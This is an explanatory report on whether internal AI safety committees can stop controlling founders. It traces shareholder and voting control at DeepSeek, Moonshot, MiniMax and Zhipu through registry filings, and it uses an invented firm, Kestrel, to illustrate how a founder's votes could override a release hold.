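# Founder control, conglomerate control and independent safety review at Chinese and Korean AI companies

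## What it takes for a safety body to stop a chief executive

Companies that build advanced AI models usually have a safety body that judges whether a new model is safe enough to train further or to release. This body may be a committee of directors, an office of researchers or a single officer. It places a hold on a release when it decides that the company must meet certain conditions first. If the chief executive, the owner or the board goes ahead anyway, they override the hold. At several leading developers in China and South Korea, and at some in the United States, one founder or one family controls the company, so the person a hold would restrain may be able to replace the people who imposed it.

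Kestrel, an invented developer, is a joint-stock company in mainland China. Its three-member safety committee finds that a new model gives a novice usable help with growing a dangerous pathogen, and votes to hold the release until engineers have fixed the problem. The founder, who is also the chief executive, thinks the tests exaggerate the danger, and a competitor is launching next week. She casts 56 percent of the shareholders' votes and chose the board that appointed the committee. She can ask the directors to lift the hold, and if they refuse, she can replace them with people who will agree, all without breaking a rule.

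### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

Under the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023), shareholders elect and replace the directors and can amend the articles of association, the company's constitution. The board decides business plans, sets up internal departments, and appoints and dismisses the "manager", the statute's term for the chief executive. The manager has whatever powers the articles or the board grant. The arrangement is much the same in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board committee can use the board's powers only as far as a board resolution or the bylaws allow. A safety body therefore has only delegated powers, which whoever granted them can usually withdraw.

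Shareholders of Delaware companies normally cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves. A majority owner can instead elect friendly directors and have them dismiss the chief executive, as the law firm Hodgson Russ explains in a note on *Gorman v. Salamone*. A chief executive who is also the majority owner can avoid dismissal by electing friendly directors.

Slightly more than half of the votes is normally enough to fill every seat on the board, because each seat is voted on separately. In a Chinese joint-stock company, only votes cast at the meeting count, so if the holders of a fifth of all votes don't take part, anything above 40 percent of all votes is enough. Shareholders can remove a director by the same majority, with effect from the day of the vote, although a director dismissed early without good reason can claim compensation.

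*Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013), a Delaware court opinion, describes a dispute between a board and a chief executive who controlled most of the votes. Allegro Development's board removed Eldon Klaassen as chief executive. He responded by using a written consent, a shareholder decision that needs no meeting, to remove two directors and fill three seats. Each side then disputed the other's right to act. Kestrel's founder would have to move more slowly, because an extra shareholders' meeting in a Chinese joint-stock company requires 15 days' notice. If her directors supported the committee, the hold would probably last at least those two weeks.

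Some rules limit a majority owner's power to remove directors. In Delaware, shareholders of a company whose directors serve staggered terms can normally remove them only for cause. In South Korea, electing a director takes a simple majority of the votes present and at least a quarter of all shares, but removing one takes two-thirds of the votes present and at least a third of all shares, according to Park, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*. An owner with 56 percent might have to wait for a stubborn director's term to end.

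Large Korean listed companies also face cumulative voting, in which each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill and a shareholder may give them all to one candidate. Since 10 September 2026, listed companies with assets of 2 trillion won or more can no longer opt out when shareholders ask for it (Invest Korea, 2025). Suppose five seats are open and the owner holds 60 of 100 shares, which gives the owner 300 votes and everyone else 200. If the others put 100 votes behind each of two candidates, both will win seats, because the owner would need more than 400 votes to elect four candidates ahead of them. Those two directors can ask awkward questions and see the board papers, but the owner's side can still outvote them three to two.

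### Money, votes and independence

A founder's share of a company's value can be a poor guide to her power over it. Kestrel's founder owns 20 percent of the shares directly, and a limited partnership for staff and early backers owns another 36 percent. She put up only 5 percent of the partnership's money, but as its general partner she manages it and votes all its shares. Her economic interest, or share of the company's value, is 20 + (0.05 × 36) = 21.8 percent, while her voting control is 20 + 36 = 56 percent. An analyst can find her economic interest by look-through, which means tracing each registered shareholder back through funds and partnerships to its final owners. Her voting control depends on who manages the partnership, which a list of owners may not show.

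Shares with extra votes create the same gap. At the Shanghai developer MiniMax, the founder's holding vehicles had 72.1 percent of the votes when the company listed in January 2026 and 22.7 percent of the shares after a share sale that July, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese share registers. The two figures are from different dates, so they are not exactly comparable. Investors can also create the gap by accepting shares without votes, as outside backers of DeepSeek reportedly did in 2026.

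A safety body's independence can be formal or practical. The body is formally independent if its members have no management job and no business ties to the owner, and its charter lets them refuse. Its practical independence is how freely they can still act after they have refused. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that formal independence often fails to produce practical independence. Independent directors normally need the controlling shareholder's support to win and keep their seats, so they have reason to go along, or at least little reason to resist.

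Independent directors sometimes resist a controlling shareholder who can remove them. *Director Independence and the "Threat of Removal"*, a post on the corporate law blog The Race to the Bottom, discusses a lawsuit over one such case. According to the plaintiffs, a controlling shareholder's financial adviser reminded a committee of independent directors, which was considering the shareholder's offer, that the majority owner could replace them. The committee still rejected the offer and made a counter-proposal. Directors' character therefore matters, but an outsider can rarely judge it in advance. A chief executive can also have power over a board without a controlling stake, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when he returned within days of his dismissal.

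### Five questions to ask of any firm

1. Who can elect and remove the directors?
2. Who appoints, pays and dismisses the members of the safety body?
3. Can the body impose a hold itself or only advise, and does it see the test results?
4. Who can override it, and does anyone record or disclose an override?
5. Would anyone outside the firm enforce its decision?

**Electing the directors.** The board is a stronger check on the chief executive when no single person or family can fill most of its seats, either because votes are widely spread or because the charter reserves seats for a class of shares that somebody else holds. The Delaware Code allows reserved seats, and only the holders of that class can then remove their directors without cause. At the weak end, a small Chinese company can have a single director instead of a board, and that director may also be its manager. Cases in between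 can be misleading, because a company can truthfully announce that five of its nine directors are independent even when the founder's votes elected all nine.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) recommends that the ethics board's members choose their own successors, and that they be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason, never for how they decided a case. It also warns that a company can use funding as leverage. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts and has no say over AI releases, is funded through a trust that Meta pays into several years ahead. An internal committee lacks this protection, since senior management or the board of directors can disband it at will.

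A safety committee is poorly placed to stop a chief executive if its members are employees whose jobs and bonuses depend on that person. Even a committee of capable people may report to the executive it is supposed to restrain. Sometimes the chief executive is also a member. OpenAI's Sam Altman sat on the company's safety committee until 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. Reorganisation can also weaken a safety body without anyone being fired. OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. There is a respectable case for doing so, because colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, but the episode shows that management had the power to make the change.

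**Holding or advising.** Whether a safety body can hold a release or only advise a delay can depend on a single verb. In *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, later described an ability to "request delays". He may have been speaking loosely, but a request leaves the decision with someone else. Even full power to refuse a release is of little use if the committee never sees alarming test results, and it relies on company leadership to brief it on them. Schuett and colleagues point out that management can withhold or slant information, or bury the important page in a long document.

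*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a much stronger check for a state-run laboratory. Any member of staff could trigger an initial halt, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. To resume training, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the risk is tolerable, so the burden of proof would fall on those who want to proceed. However, the laboratory's board would be backed by an act of Congress, and a company cannot pass such a law for itself.

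The AI ethics board at Axon, the American maker of the Taser, was purely advisory. In 2022 it voted 8–4 against a limited pilot of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later the company announced a far broader plan to station such drones in schools and other public places. Nine board members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had always known their role was advisory, but that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

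**Overriding a hold.** Someone normally has final authority over a hold, and a company may have good reasons for wanting a way to overrule a mistaken committee. The strength of the safeguard depends on how much difficulty and scrutiny the person ordering an override faces. Schuett and colleagues suggest, for example, that the board of directors might need the same voting majority as the ethics board had. Requiring written reasons and prompt disclosure would add further scrutiny. In the weakest arrangements, the chief executive can override a hold alone and without disclosing it.

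Existing policies mostly let executives make the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers. Only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored above 25 percent for oversight by a board risk committee, and both scored 90 percent. Even at OpenAI, leadership could decide without its internal advisory group, although the board could reverse the decision. The scores are better evidence of what companies have promised than of what they do, because companies revise their policies and may not follow them.

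When companies don't disclose their safety committees' decisions, it is hard to tell whether those committees can stop a chief executive. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, cited confidentiality when he declined to tell Fortune whether it had ever halted a release. If a chief executive is not known to have overridden a committee, the reason may be that he follows its decisions or that it never refuses a release.

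A safety body set up as a separate legal entity can hold a contract that makes its decisions binding. According to Schuett and colleagues, it still cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. A statute can go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of a violation, which OpenAI disputes. A million dollars is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the law is of little help if the developer never promised in its framework to respect a hold.

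Publicity is less predictable. Axon paused its drone project days after announcing it, MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations led to the pause after the vote had failed to stop the project. Yet the company later bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup (2023). Outside evaluators can also be less independent than they look. None of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues examined contained a promise to let evaluators report their findings without interference.

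### Kestrel's answers

Kestrel does poorly on the first question because its founder elects the whole board. It does not do much better on the second, because two of the committee's three members are employees whose pay she sets and the third is a professor on a one-year contract. It does well on the third, because a board resolution lets the committee impose a hold and the testers send their results directly to the committee. The board can lift a hold by simple majority, and the minutes stay private. No regulator, contract partner or evaluator has any right to intervene.

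Kestrel can truthfully say that its safety committee can stop any release, but a shareholders' meeting could soon change that by electing new directors, who can rewrite the committee's powers or appoint new members. A weak first answer can therefore undo good answers to the next three, so the five answers can't simply be added up into a score.

Setting out the committee's powers in the company's articles, and having the other shareholders appoint it, would help a good deal. Under China's *Company Law*, amending the articles takes two-thirds of the votes at the meeting. The founder has 56 percent, so she could not repeal these provisions alone if the other shareholders attended. If holders of 16 percent of the votes stayed away, her shares would carry exactly two-thirds of the votes at the meeting. Directors who broke the articles and caused the company serious loss would also have to compensate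 it, though a director whose objection was recorded in the minutes could avoid liability. However, the company cannot rely on limits in its articles against an outsider who dealt with the board in good faith, so a customer's contract for the model might stand.

A firm can score badly on all five questions and still behave safely. Kestrel's founder might be the most cautious person at the company, and with 56 percent of the votes she could delay a model that impatient investors wanted released. The test measures whether the safety body's refusal would hold if she disagreed with it, not how careful she is. And a firm that scores very well may have a committee that approves everything.

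## Tracing the votes at DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou that became known worldwide in early 2025 for capable models that cost little to train. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund, and accepted no outside money for almost three years. In 2026 the company reportedly raised about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two rounds, but Liang can still decide nearly every shareholder vote. DeepSeek is private and, as Reuters noted, has no routine disclosure duties, so outsiders have to use the Chinese company registry to work out who controls it.

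### Opening up the shareholders

The registry is public, and commercial databases such as Qichacha and Tianyancha republish its entries. For a limited liability company like DeepSeek, the registry lists the shareholders and the registered capital each has subscribed. Registered capital is a nominal sum, and investors often pay far more for their shares. Shareholders vote in proportion to their subscribed capital unless the company's articles provide otherwise.

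Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Company wholly owns DeepSeek's Beijing company, so tracing the votes starts with the Hangzhou company's shareholders. *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile by the American data firm Exovera, reports that there were only two in January 2025. Liang held 1 percent, and a limited partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held the other 99 percent.

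Read literally, that register makes Liang a minor shareholder. But he also had 50.1 percent of Cheng'en. A second partnership, Ningbo Chengxin, had 49.8 percent of it, and a small company called Ningbo Chengpu had 0.1 percent. Exovera's table gives 68.21 percent for both Chengxin and Chengpu, under the heading of Liang's hedge fund group. If that is Liang's own share of each, his economic interest works out as follows:

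- In Cheng'en: 50.1 + (0.6821 × 49.9) = 84.14 percent
- In DeepSeek: 1 + (0.99 × 84.14) = 84.3 percent

Exovera's own figure for DeepSeek is 84.29 percent, so the reading is almost certainly right.

Chengpu is Cheng'en's general partner, so it casts all of Cheng'en's votes, although it put up only a thousandth of the money. Liang held about 68 percent of Chengpu, a company with 30,000 yuan of registered capital, and this gave him control of 99 percent of the votes at DeepSeek.

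### April 2026: a veto in his own name

In April 2026 Liang contributed all of a 5 million yuan increase in DeepSeek's registered capital, from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liu's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* reported that his direct stake rose from 1 to 34 percent. Cheng'en's contribution stayed at 9.9 million yuan, so its share fell to 66 percent.

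The 34 percent matters because special resolutions under China's Company Law need at least two-thirds of the votes. Digitimes lists charter changes, capital adjustments, mergers and dissolution among the decisions that require one. The threshold is two-thirds of all votes in a limited liability company, but only two-thirds of the votes present at the meeting in a joint-stock company such as Kestrel.

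These decisions need at least two-thirds of the votes, so a shareholder with more than a third can block them alone. Once Liang had 34 percent, the other shareholders together had 66 percent, just short of the threshold.

A veto of this kind only lets its holder block changes. Electing a director takes more than half of the votes, so 34 percent would not have let Liang choose the directors, though he could already do that through Cheng'en. The veto protected him because even if he lost Cheng'en's votes, nobody could rewrite the articles or issue new shares without him. Digital Today noted that the change coincided with DeepSeek's first move to raise outside funding.

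Liu gave Liang's effective ownership after the increase as 84.3 percent, which is the old figure. The new figure should have been 34 + (0.66 × 84.14) = 89.5 percent. The database behind the report had probably not yet recalculated it.

### June 2026: money without votes

DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in June 2026 at about 51 billion yuan. Investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, according to The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the other commercial investors are limited partners in this partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which means they supply money but don't manage it. They are not shareholders of DeepSeek, so they have no vote at its shareholders' meetings.

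A state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, paid about 1 billion yuan for shares in DeepSeek itself and was the only outside institution to get a vote, according to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). In the July register, Chengli held 8.52 percent and the fund held 0.28 percent. Liang's direct stake fell to about 31 percent, so he lost the personal one-third veto he had held for less than three months. He did not need it, because he also had the votes of Cheng'en and Chengli.

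动察Beating also reported that the investors in Chengli had agreed to a five-year lock-up. Lock-ups are usually meant to stop early investors from selling all at once, but this one also affects control, because Chengli's general partner votes the shares as long as they stay in Chengli. If the investors could withdraw and sell their shares, the buyers would get the votes.

It is unclear which shares Liang's own contribution paid for. He put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), but his direct holding was 5.1 million yuan of registered capital both before and after the round. At the price another investor disclosed, the new shares of Chengli and the state fund were worth about 31 billion yuan, which equals the 51 billion total minus Liang's 20 billion. He may have paid the money for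 the shares he took in April, but the register doesn't record what anyone paid.

### November 2026: control through a general partner

The registry recorded a second, larger funding round on 17 November 2026. A new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, took 17.2650 percent of DeepSeek, and the state fund increased its stake, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

Chengyan began in August as a shell with 6,000 yuan of capital, owned by Liang and his company Hangzhou Chengce. Then 31 investors joined and Liang left as a direct partner. Chengce, 99 percent of which belongs to Liang, saw its share fall from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent, as 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. But Chengce remained the general partner of Chengyan, as it is of Chengli, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*.

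The two calculations now give wildly different answers:

- Liang's economic interest through Chengyan: 99% × 0.0001% × 17.265% = about 0.000017 percent of DeepSeek
- Liang's votes through Chengyan: 17.265 percent of DeepSeek

An owner's financial stake shrinks at each link in a chain of companies, so an analyst has to multiply the percentages to calculate it, but control isn't diluted this way. Liang controls Chengce, which decides how Chengyan votes its whole block. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, an interest worth somewhat over 100,000 yuan lets Liang direct the votes of shares worth about 106 billion.

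The investors have a stake in DeepSeek's value but no votes. Tencent, for example, supplied 9.5653 percent of Chengyan's capital, which gives it 1.65 percent of DeepSeek's value. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that some investors asked for better terms and found that the terms were not negotiable, and that at least one state-owned investor stayed out because its own policy ruled out such a structure.

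The state's investment in DeepSeek grew much faster than its voting power. State investors supplied about 27 percent of the second round, up from 2 percent of the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Information. Their second-round investment alone would be worth nearly 5 percent of DeepSeek. The only state stake that carries votes at DeepSeek is the national AI fund's 0.3925 percent, though the state may have influence by other means.

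Liang would have kept control in November without the partnerships. Even if every outside investor had held voting shares directly, they would have had 24.7 percent between them, too little to block a special resolution. The partnerships give him more room to dilute his stake later. If DeepSeek listed and sold new shares that made up 10 percent of the enlarged company, Liang would have almost 90 percent of the votes with the investors' share included, but only 67.8 percent without it, barely above two-thirds.

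### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Liang's total stake at 84.3 percent, 81.6 percent, "over 75 percent" and 67.42 percent. All four figures describe his economic interest and differ mainly because they refer to different dates. The table applies the same calculation to each register, assuming that Cheng'en's own partners have not changed since January 2025.

| | Jan 2025 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Nov 2026 |
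|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered capital (million yuan) | 10.00 | 15.00 | 16.45 | 19.92 |
| Liang, directly | 1% | 34% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Cheng'en (Liang and early partners) | 99% | 66% | 60.2% | 49.7% |
| Chengli (first-round investors) | – | – | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Chengyan (second-round investors) | – | – | – | 17.3% |
| National AI fund | – | – | 0.28% | 0.39% |
| Liang's economic interest, calculated | 84.3% | 89.5% | 81.7% | 67.4% |
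| Liang's economic interest, as published | 84.29% | 84.3% | 81.6%; "over 75%" | 67.42% |
| Votes Liang can direct | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

WireScreen traced the 81.6 percent figure on 6 August, after the first round. 动察Beating published its figure of "over 75 percent" in October but based it on the July register, so it is accurate but imprecise. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) gives 67.42 percent, which matches the calculation to two decimal places and suggests that Cheng'en's partners have indeed stayed the same.

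Between April and November, Liang's economic interest fell by about 22 percentage points, but the share of votes he can direct fell by less than half a point. Anyone following only the headline percentages would have wrongly concluded that he was giving up control.

### What is on file and what is only reported

Registry filings list the shareholders, their percentages and the partners in Chengyan, and identify its general partner, but they do not give the sums raised. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* pointed out that the November filing does not disclose the size of the financing. DeepSeek has not published it either. The figures of 51 and 105.5 billion yuan, Liang's 20 billion and the five-year lock-up all come from news reports, most of which rely on unnamed people close to the deals.

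One price is more reliable because an investor had to disclose it. Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, announced in July that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, Reuters reported. That implies a value of about 351 billion yuan for the whole company. Filings by listed investors are worth checking when a private company discloses little.

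According to the filings, the commercial investors hold no shares in DeepSeek itself, which implies that they have no votes there. They may have other rights, such as a private promise that Liang will consult them, but nobody has published the contracts.

### Directors, managers and a missing safety body

In January 2025 DeepSeek had no board. Exovera's profile names Pei Tian as the company's sole executive director, general manager and legal representative, the person who can sign on its behalf. Wang Miaojun, the head of compliance at High-Flyer, was the supervisor, who in Chinese companies checks on the directors. Liang held none of these offices, so an analyst relying on a list of officers would have missed him, although the press calls him chief executive and Exovera describes researchers as reporting directly to him.

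These entries are almost two years old, and DeepSeek has since begun to expand its management, appointing the former venture investor Yan Wentao as chief financial officer in September 2026. It may also have enlarged its board, or may do so soon, but Liang's votes would elect the members.

DeepSeek has no publicly known safety body with the power to hold a release. The registry wouldn't show one, since companies don't register internal committees. In *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)*, a transcript that circulated after Liang's meeting with investors, he says that the company has no formal organisation and runs on a vision that nobody has written down. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, a safety committee with a written mandate would be out of character for the company. Safety work may still happen informally, but informal objections depend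 on Liang's willingness to listen.

A stock exchange listing would require DeepSeek to disclose more. The company reportedly plans to file a prospectus for the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, by the end of 2026 and to list in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put the possible listing in early 2027. Chinese rules require a prospectus to name the company's directors and senior managers, every holder of 5 percent or more, and the person who actually controls the company. It must also describe special voting arrangements. DeepSeek would have to become a joint-stock company before listing, and listed companies must have independent directors.

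A prospectus can also reveal agreements between shareholders. WireScreen found in Zhipu's prospectus the share that the company's controlling group holds under an agreement to vote together, so no one had to reconstruct the figure. But DeepSeek could meet all of these requirements without having a safety body, and if it had one, it would not have to publish a decision to override it.

### Who can elect and remove DeepSeek's directors

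According to the November register, Liang directs 99.6 percent of the votes, and the only shareholder outside his control has 0.39 percent. He can elect or dismiss any director, and he has more than the two-thirds needed to amend the articles. If DeepSeek created a safety committee and wrote its powers into the articles, he could remove those powers at the next shareholders' meeting. Kestrel's founder, with 56 percent, would need support from other shareholders or a low turnout to do the same.

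Liang's control is most vulnerable at Cheng'en. Without Cheng'en's votes, Liang would have 49.9 percent, Cheng'en would have 49.7 percent, and the state fund's 0.39 percent would decide any contested election of a director. This is unlikely, since Liang owns about 84 percent of Cheng'en's value and, on the 2025 figures, most of its general partner, Chengpu. But analysts should check who owns Chengpu after every new filing, however small the company looks.

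Several terms that could change who controls DeepSeek are not in any register. China's partnership law requires a limited partnership's agreement to set out how the partners can remove the managing partner, but the agreements for Chengli and Chengyan are private. The published percentages would also be the same even if DeepSeek's articles gave some shares more votes than their capital suggests, or if the state fund had a contractual veto over particular decisions.

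A registered owner can also be holding shares for someone else. WireScreen attributes 1.7 and 1.0 percent of DeepSeek to two of Tencent's founders, Pony Ma and Xu Chenye. Their combined stake is close to the roughly 2.8 percent that Tencent's reported first-round investment would have bought, so the two men may only be the registered owners of a vehicle that holds the stake for Tencent. Someone could likewise hold shares for Liang, or Liang for someone else.

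## Founder control at Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, and what a stock exchange listing changes

Liang Wenfeng has far more votes than he needs to control DeepSeek, while the people who control three rival Chinese developers have smaller margins. In August 2026 Yang Zhilin had a narrow majority of the shares in Moonshot's main Chinese company. Yan Junjie controls MiniMax through shares with ten votes each, and eight shareholders control Zhipu by voting together. MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and Moonshot is preparing to list there, so outsiders can learn more about these companies than about DeepSeek.

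### Moonshot's narrow majority

Moonshot develops the Kimi models in Beijing. WireScreen counted thirteen direct shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company on 6 August 2026. Yang, the founder and chief executive, owned 51.8 percent. An investment fund owned 11.8 percent, and smaller shareholders, including Tencent, owned the rest.

With 51.8 percent, Yang could elect and remove every director of the Beijing company by himself. He could also block any special resolution, but he was short of the two-thirds needed to pass one. Because the company had become a joint-stock company in July, his shares alone would have been enough to pass one if holders of 22.3 percent of the votes stayed away from the meeting. His position was much like that of Kestrel's founder.

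That figure is out of date because Moonshot has since issued many new shares. Its registered capital rose from about 1.52 million to 2.24 million yuan in August, according to 第一财经's *月之暗面增资至224万 增幅约47%* (2026), and had reached 14.37 million by October, according to 财经网's *月之暗面增资至约1437万* (2026). Yang's stake in August was about 0.79 million yuan of registered capital. If he took none of the new shares, he now has 5.5 percent. He would have needed about half of them to keep his majority.

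He may well have received that many. A company can raise its registered capital by turning reserves into shares for its existing holders, which leaves everyone's percentage unchanged. The October notices list Yang first among the shareholders but give no percentages.

### Moonshot's overseas holding company

Even in August, the 51.8 percent figure may not have reflected Yang's power over the whole group. Moonshot raised money from foreign investors through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Many Chinese start-ups do the same. Investors buy shares in the overseas company, which controls the mainland business through shareholdings or contracts. The South China Morning Post reportedly described Moonshot's structure as a variable interest entity, meaning that it relies on contracts.

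Under such contracts, the registered shareholders of the mainland company usually sign over their voting rights to the overseas group. If Moonshot's shareholders did so, whoever controlled the Cayman company had the final say. That company's share register is not public, so Yang might have had more than 51.8 percent of the votes there, or much less.

Moonshot is now dismantling this structure. *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* (Osawa) links the overhaul to new steps by Chinese regulators. *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (钛媒体, 2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that by November the plan was to close the Cayman company, buy back early investors' shares and have those investors put the money into the mainland company. A single register will then cover all the shareholders. Yang's percentage on it could drop sharply without any loss of real power, because the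 old register left out the overseas investors.

Moonshot filed for a Hong Kong listing in early September, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. The company declined to comment. The filing was confidential, so the public will not see the draft prospectus until the exchange has heard the application.

Moonshot's listing could come in the first quarter of 2027 and raise up to $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. Even if Yang still had 51.8 percent, selling that many new shares would reduce that to 47.1 percent. He could still elect every director unless more than 94 percent of the votes were cast and almost everyone else opposed him. The prospectus should give his actual percentage and show whether he gets extra votes per share, as Yan does at MiniMax.

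Yang might also lose some shares in a legal dispute. Before Moonshot he co-founded Recurrent AI, which received a stake in the new company. Caixin Global reported that five of Recurrent's investors have brought arbitration in Hong Kong. They allege that Yang and his co-founder Zhang Yutao began raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the necessary waivers. Yang has denied wrongdoing. In October the two sides were discussing a settlement, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称月之暗面CEO杨植麟等高管正谈判 拟在IPO前和解股东纠纷* (2026), which cited Reuters. Based on the August figures, Yang would have lost his majority if he had given up 1.8 percent of the company.

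### MiniMax: ten votes a share, with exceptions

Yan is MiniMax's founder, chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. The company has weighted voting rights. Under its draft prospectus, each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten, and only Yan and the chief operating officer, Yun Yeyi, benefit from the Class B shares.

Yan controls 79.1 million shares, of which 74.1 million are Class B. Most of them belong to a trust he set up for his own benefit, with a professional trust company as trustee. A list that only names the owners might therefore not show his role, as DeepSeek's list of officers did not show Liang's.

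At the January listing, Yan's side held 72.1 percent of the votes with about 26 percent of the shares, going by the share counts in the prospectus. After the July share sale, his vehicles held 22.7 percent of the shares, which would still carry about 69 percent of the votes if he sold none of his own shares. He would keep a majority of the votes until MiniMax had issued enough Class A shares to cut his stake to about 10 percent.

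On some decisions, however, the extra votes do not count. Hong Kong's listing rules call these reserved matters, and every share has one vote on them:

- amending the company's memorandum or articles of association
- changing the rights of a class of shares
- appointing, electing or removing an independent director
- appointing or removing the auditors
- winding up the company voluntarily

On these questions, Yan has 22.7 percent of the votes instead of his usual 69 percent. If he tried to remove an independent director, the other shareholders could stop him by casting more than 22.7 percent against. Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder, had 12.6 percent in August, so it would need allies with a little over 10 percent. Yan could win alone only if less than 45.4 percent of the shares took part in the vote. Yun's support would bring him only to about 24.7 percent.

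At Moonshot, a founder with 51.8 percent of ordinary shares can choose the independent directors himself. Yan cannot do this at MiniMax, although he has a larger share of the votes on most questions. The independent directors' dependence on the controlling shareholder, which worried Bebchuk and Hamdani, is therefore weaker at MiniMax. It does not disappear, because the board normally proposes the candidates and outside shareholders rarely organise to nominate their own.

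The independent directors are also a minority. MiniMax's prospectus describes a nine-member board with four executive directors, two non-executive directors and three independent directors. Yan's votes decide who fills the six non-independent seats. If the three independent directors formed a safety committee and put a model on hold, the other six could vote to lift the hold.

Putting the committee's powers in the articles would protect them better, because Yan cannot amend the articles without other shareholders' support. He could still replace the six directors, but their replacements would be breaking the articles if they ignored the hold.

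Yan would lose his extra votes if he died, left the board or transferred the shares, or if the exchange decided that he was no longer fit to be a director. His share of the votes would then fall to about 19 percent, assuming Yun kept her extra votes. Other shareholders cannot trigger this by voting him off the board, because electing an executive director is not a reserved matter, so his shares carry ten votes each. Yan and Yun must also promise to follow the rules on weighted voting, and any shareholder can enforce that promise in the Hong Kong courts. The promise covers how they hold and use their votes, not which models MiniMax releases.

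### Zhipu: eight shareholders acting in concert

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department. Its chief executive is Zhang Peng. Eight shareholders who together hold 30.2 percent have agreed to vote the same way, an arrangement called "acting in concert". WireScreen took that percentage from the listing prospectus, so share sales since January may have reduced it.

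A block of 30.2 percent is often enough to win because many small shareholders don't vote. The group has a majority if less than 60.4 percent of the votes are cast. To defeat it, holders of more than 43 percent of the remaining shares would have to vote against it, and more if any outsiders backed the group. Zhipu is a mainland Chinese company, so the two-thirds rule applies to amending its articles, and the group can block an amendment on its own unless more than about 90 percent of the votes are cast.

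Hong Kong's listing rules class anyone with at least 30 percent of the votes as a controlling shareholder. Under the city's takeover code, an investor who reaches 30 percent must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares, which makes it expensive for a rival to build a block large enough to challenge the group.

The arrangement can fail if the outside shareholders unite. Zhipu's backers before the listing included Tencent, Ant and Meituan, and large investors like these are more likely to vote than people with a few hundred shares. The arrangement can also fail if members leave it. The eight members hold an average of 3.8 percent each. If two members with average holdings left, the remaining six would have 22.7 percent, and opposition from about 29 percent of the other shares could be enough to defeat them.

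How the eight settle a disagreement matters most for a safety body. Some agreements of this kind require everyone to follow the majority, and others let one named person decide. If Zhipu's members decide by majority, Zhang Peng might have to persuade several people before he could replace directors who supported a hold, and a safety committee could appeal to the other members. But if one person decides, members who agreed with the committee might have to vote against it.

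An analyst should therefore check the prospectus for the rule on disagreements, the date the agreement ends and any limits on members selling their shares. It also helps to check whether the eight members are separate people. If several are companies or partnerships under the same manager, the group may be much closer to one-person control than a group of eight separate people would be.

### What a Hong Kong listing adds

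A company listed in Hong Kong must have at least three independent directors, and they must make up at least a third of the board. It must also have an audit committee of non-executive directors, most of them independent. Companies with weighted voting rights also need a corporate governance committee, made up entirely of independent directors, to check that management runs the company for the benefit of all shareholders. These committees can ask about a dangerous model if they see it as a risk to the business, but the listing rules do not give them the power to stop its release.

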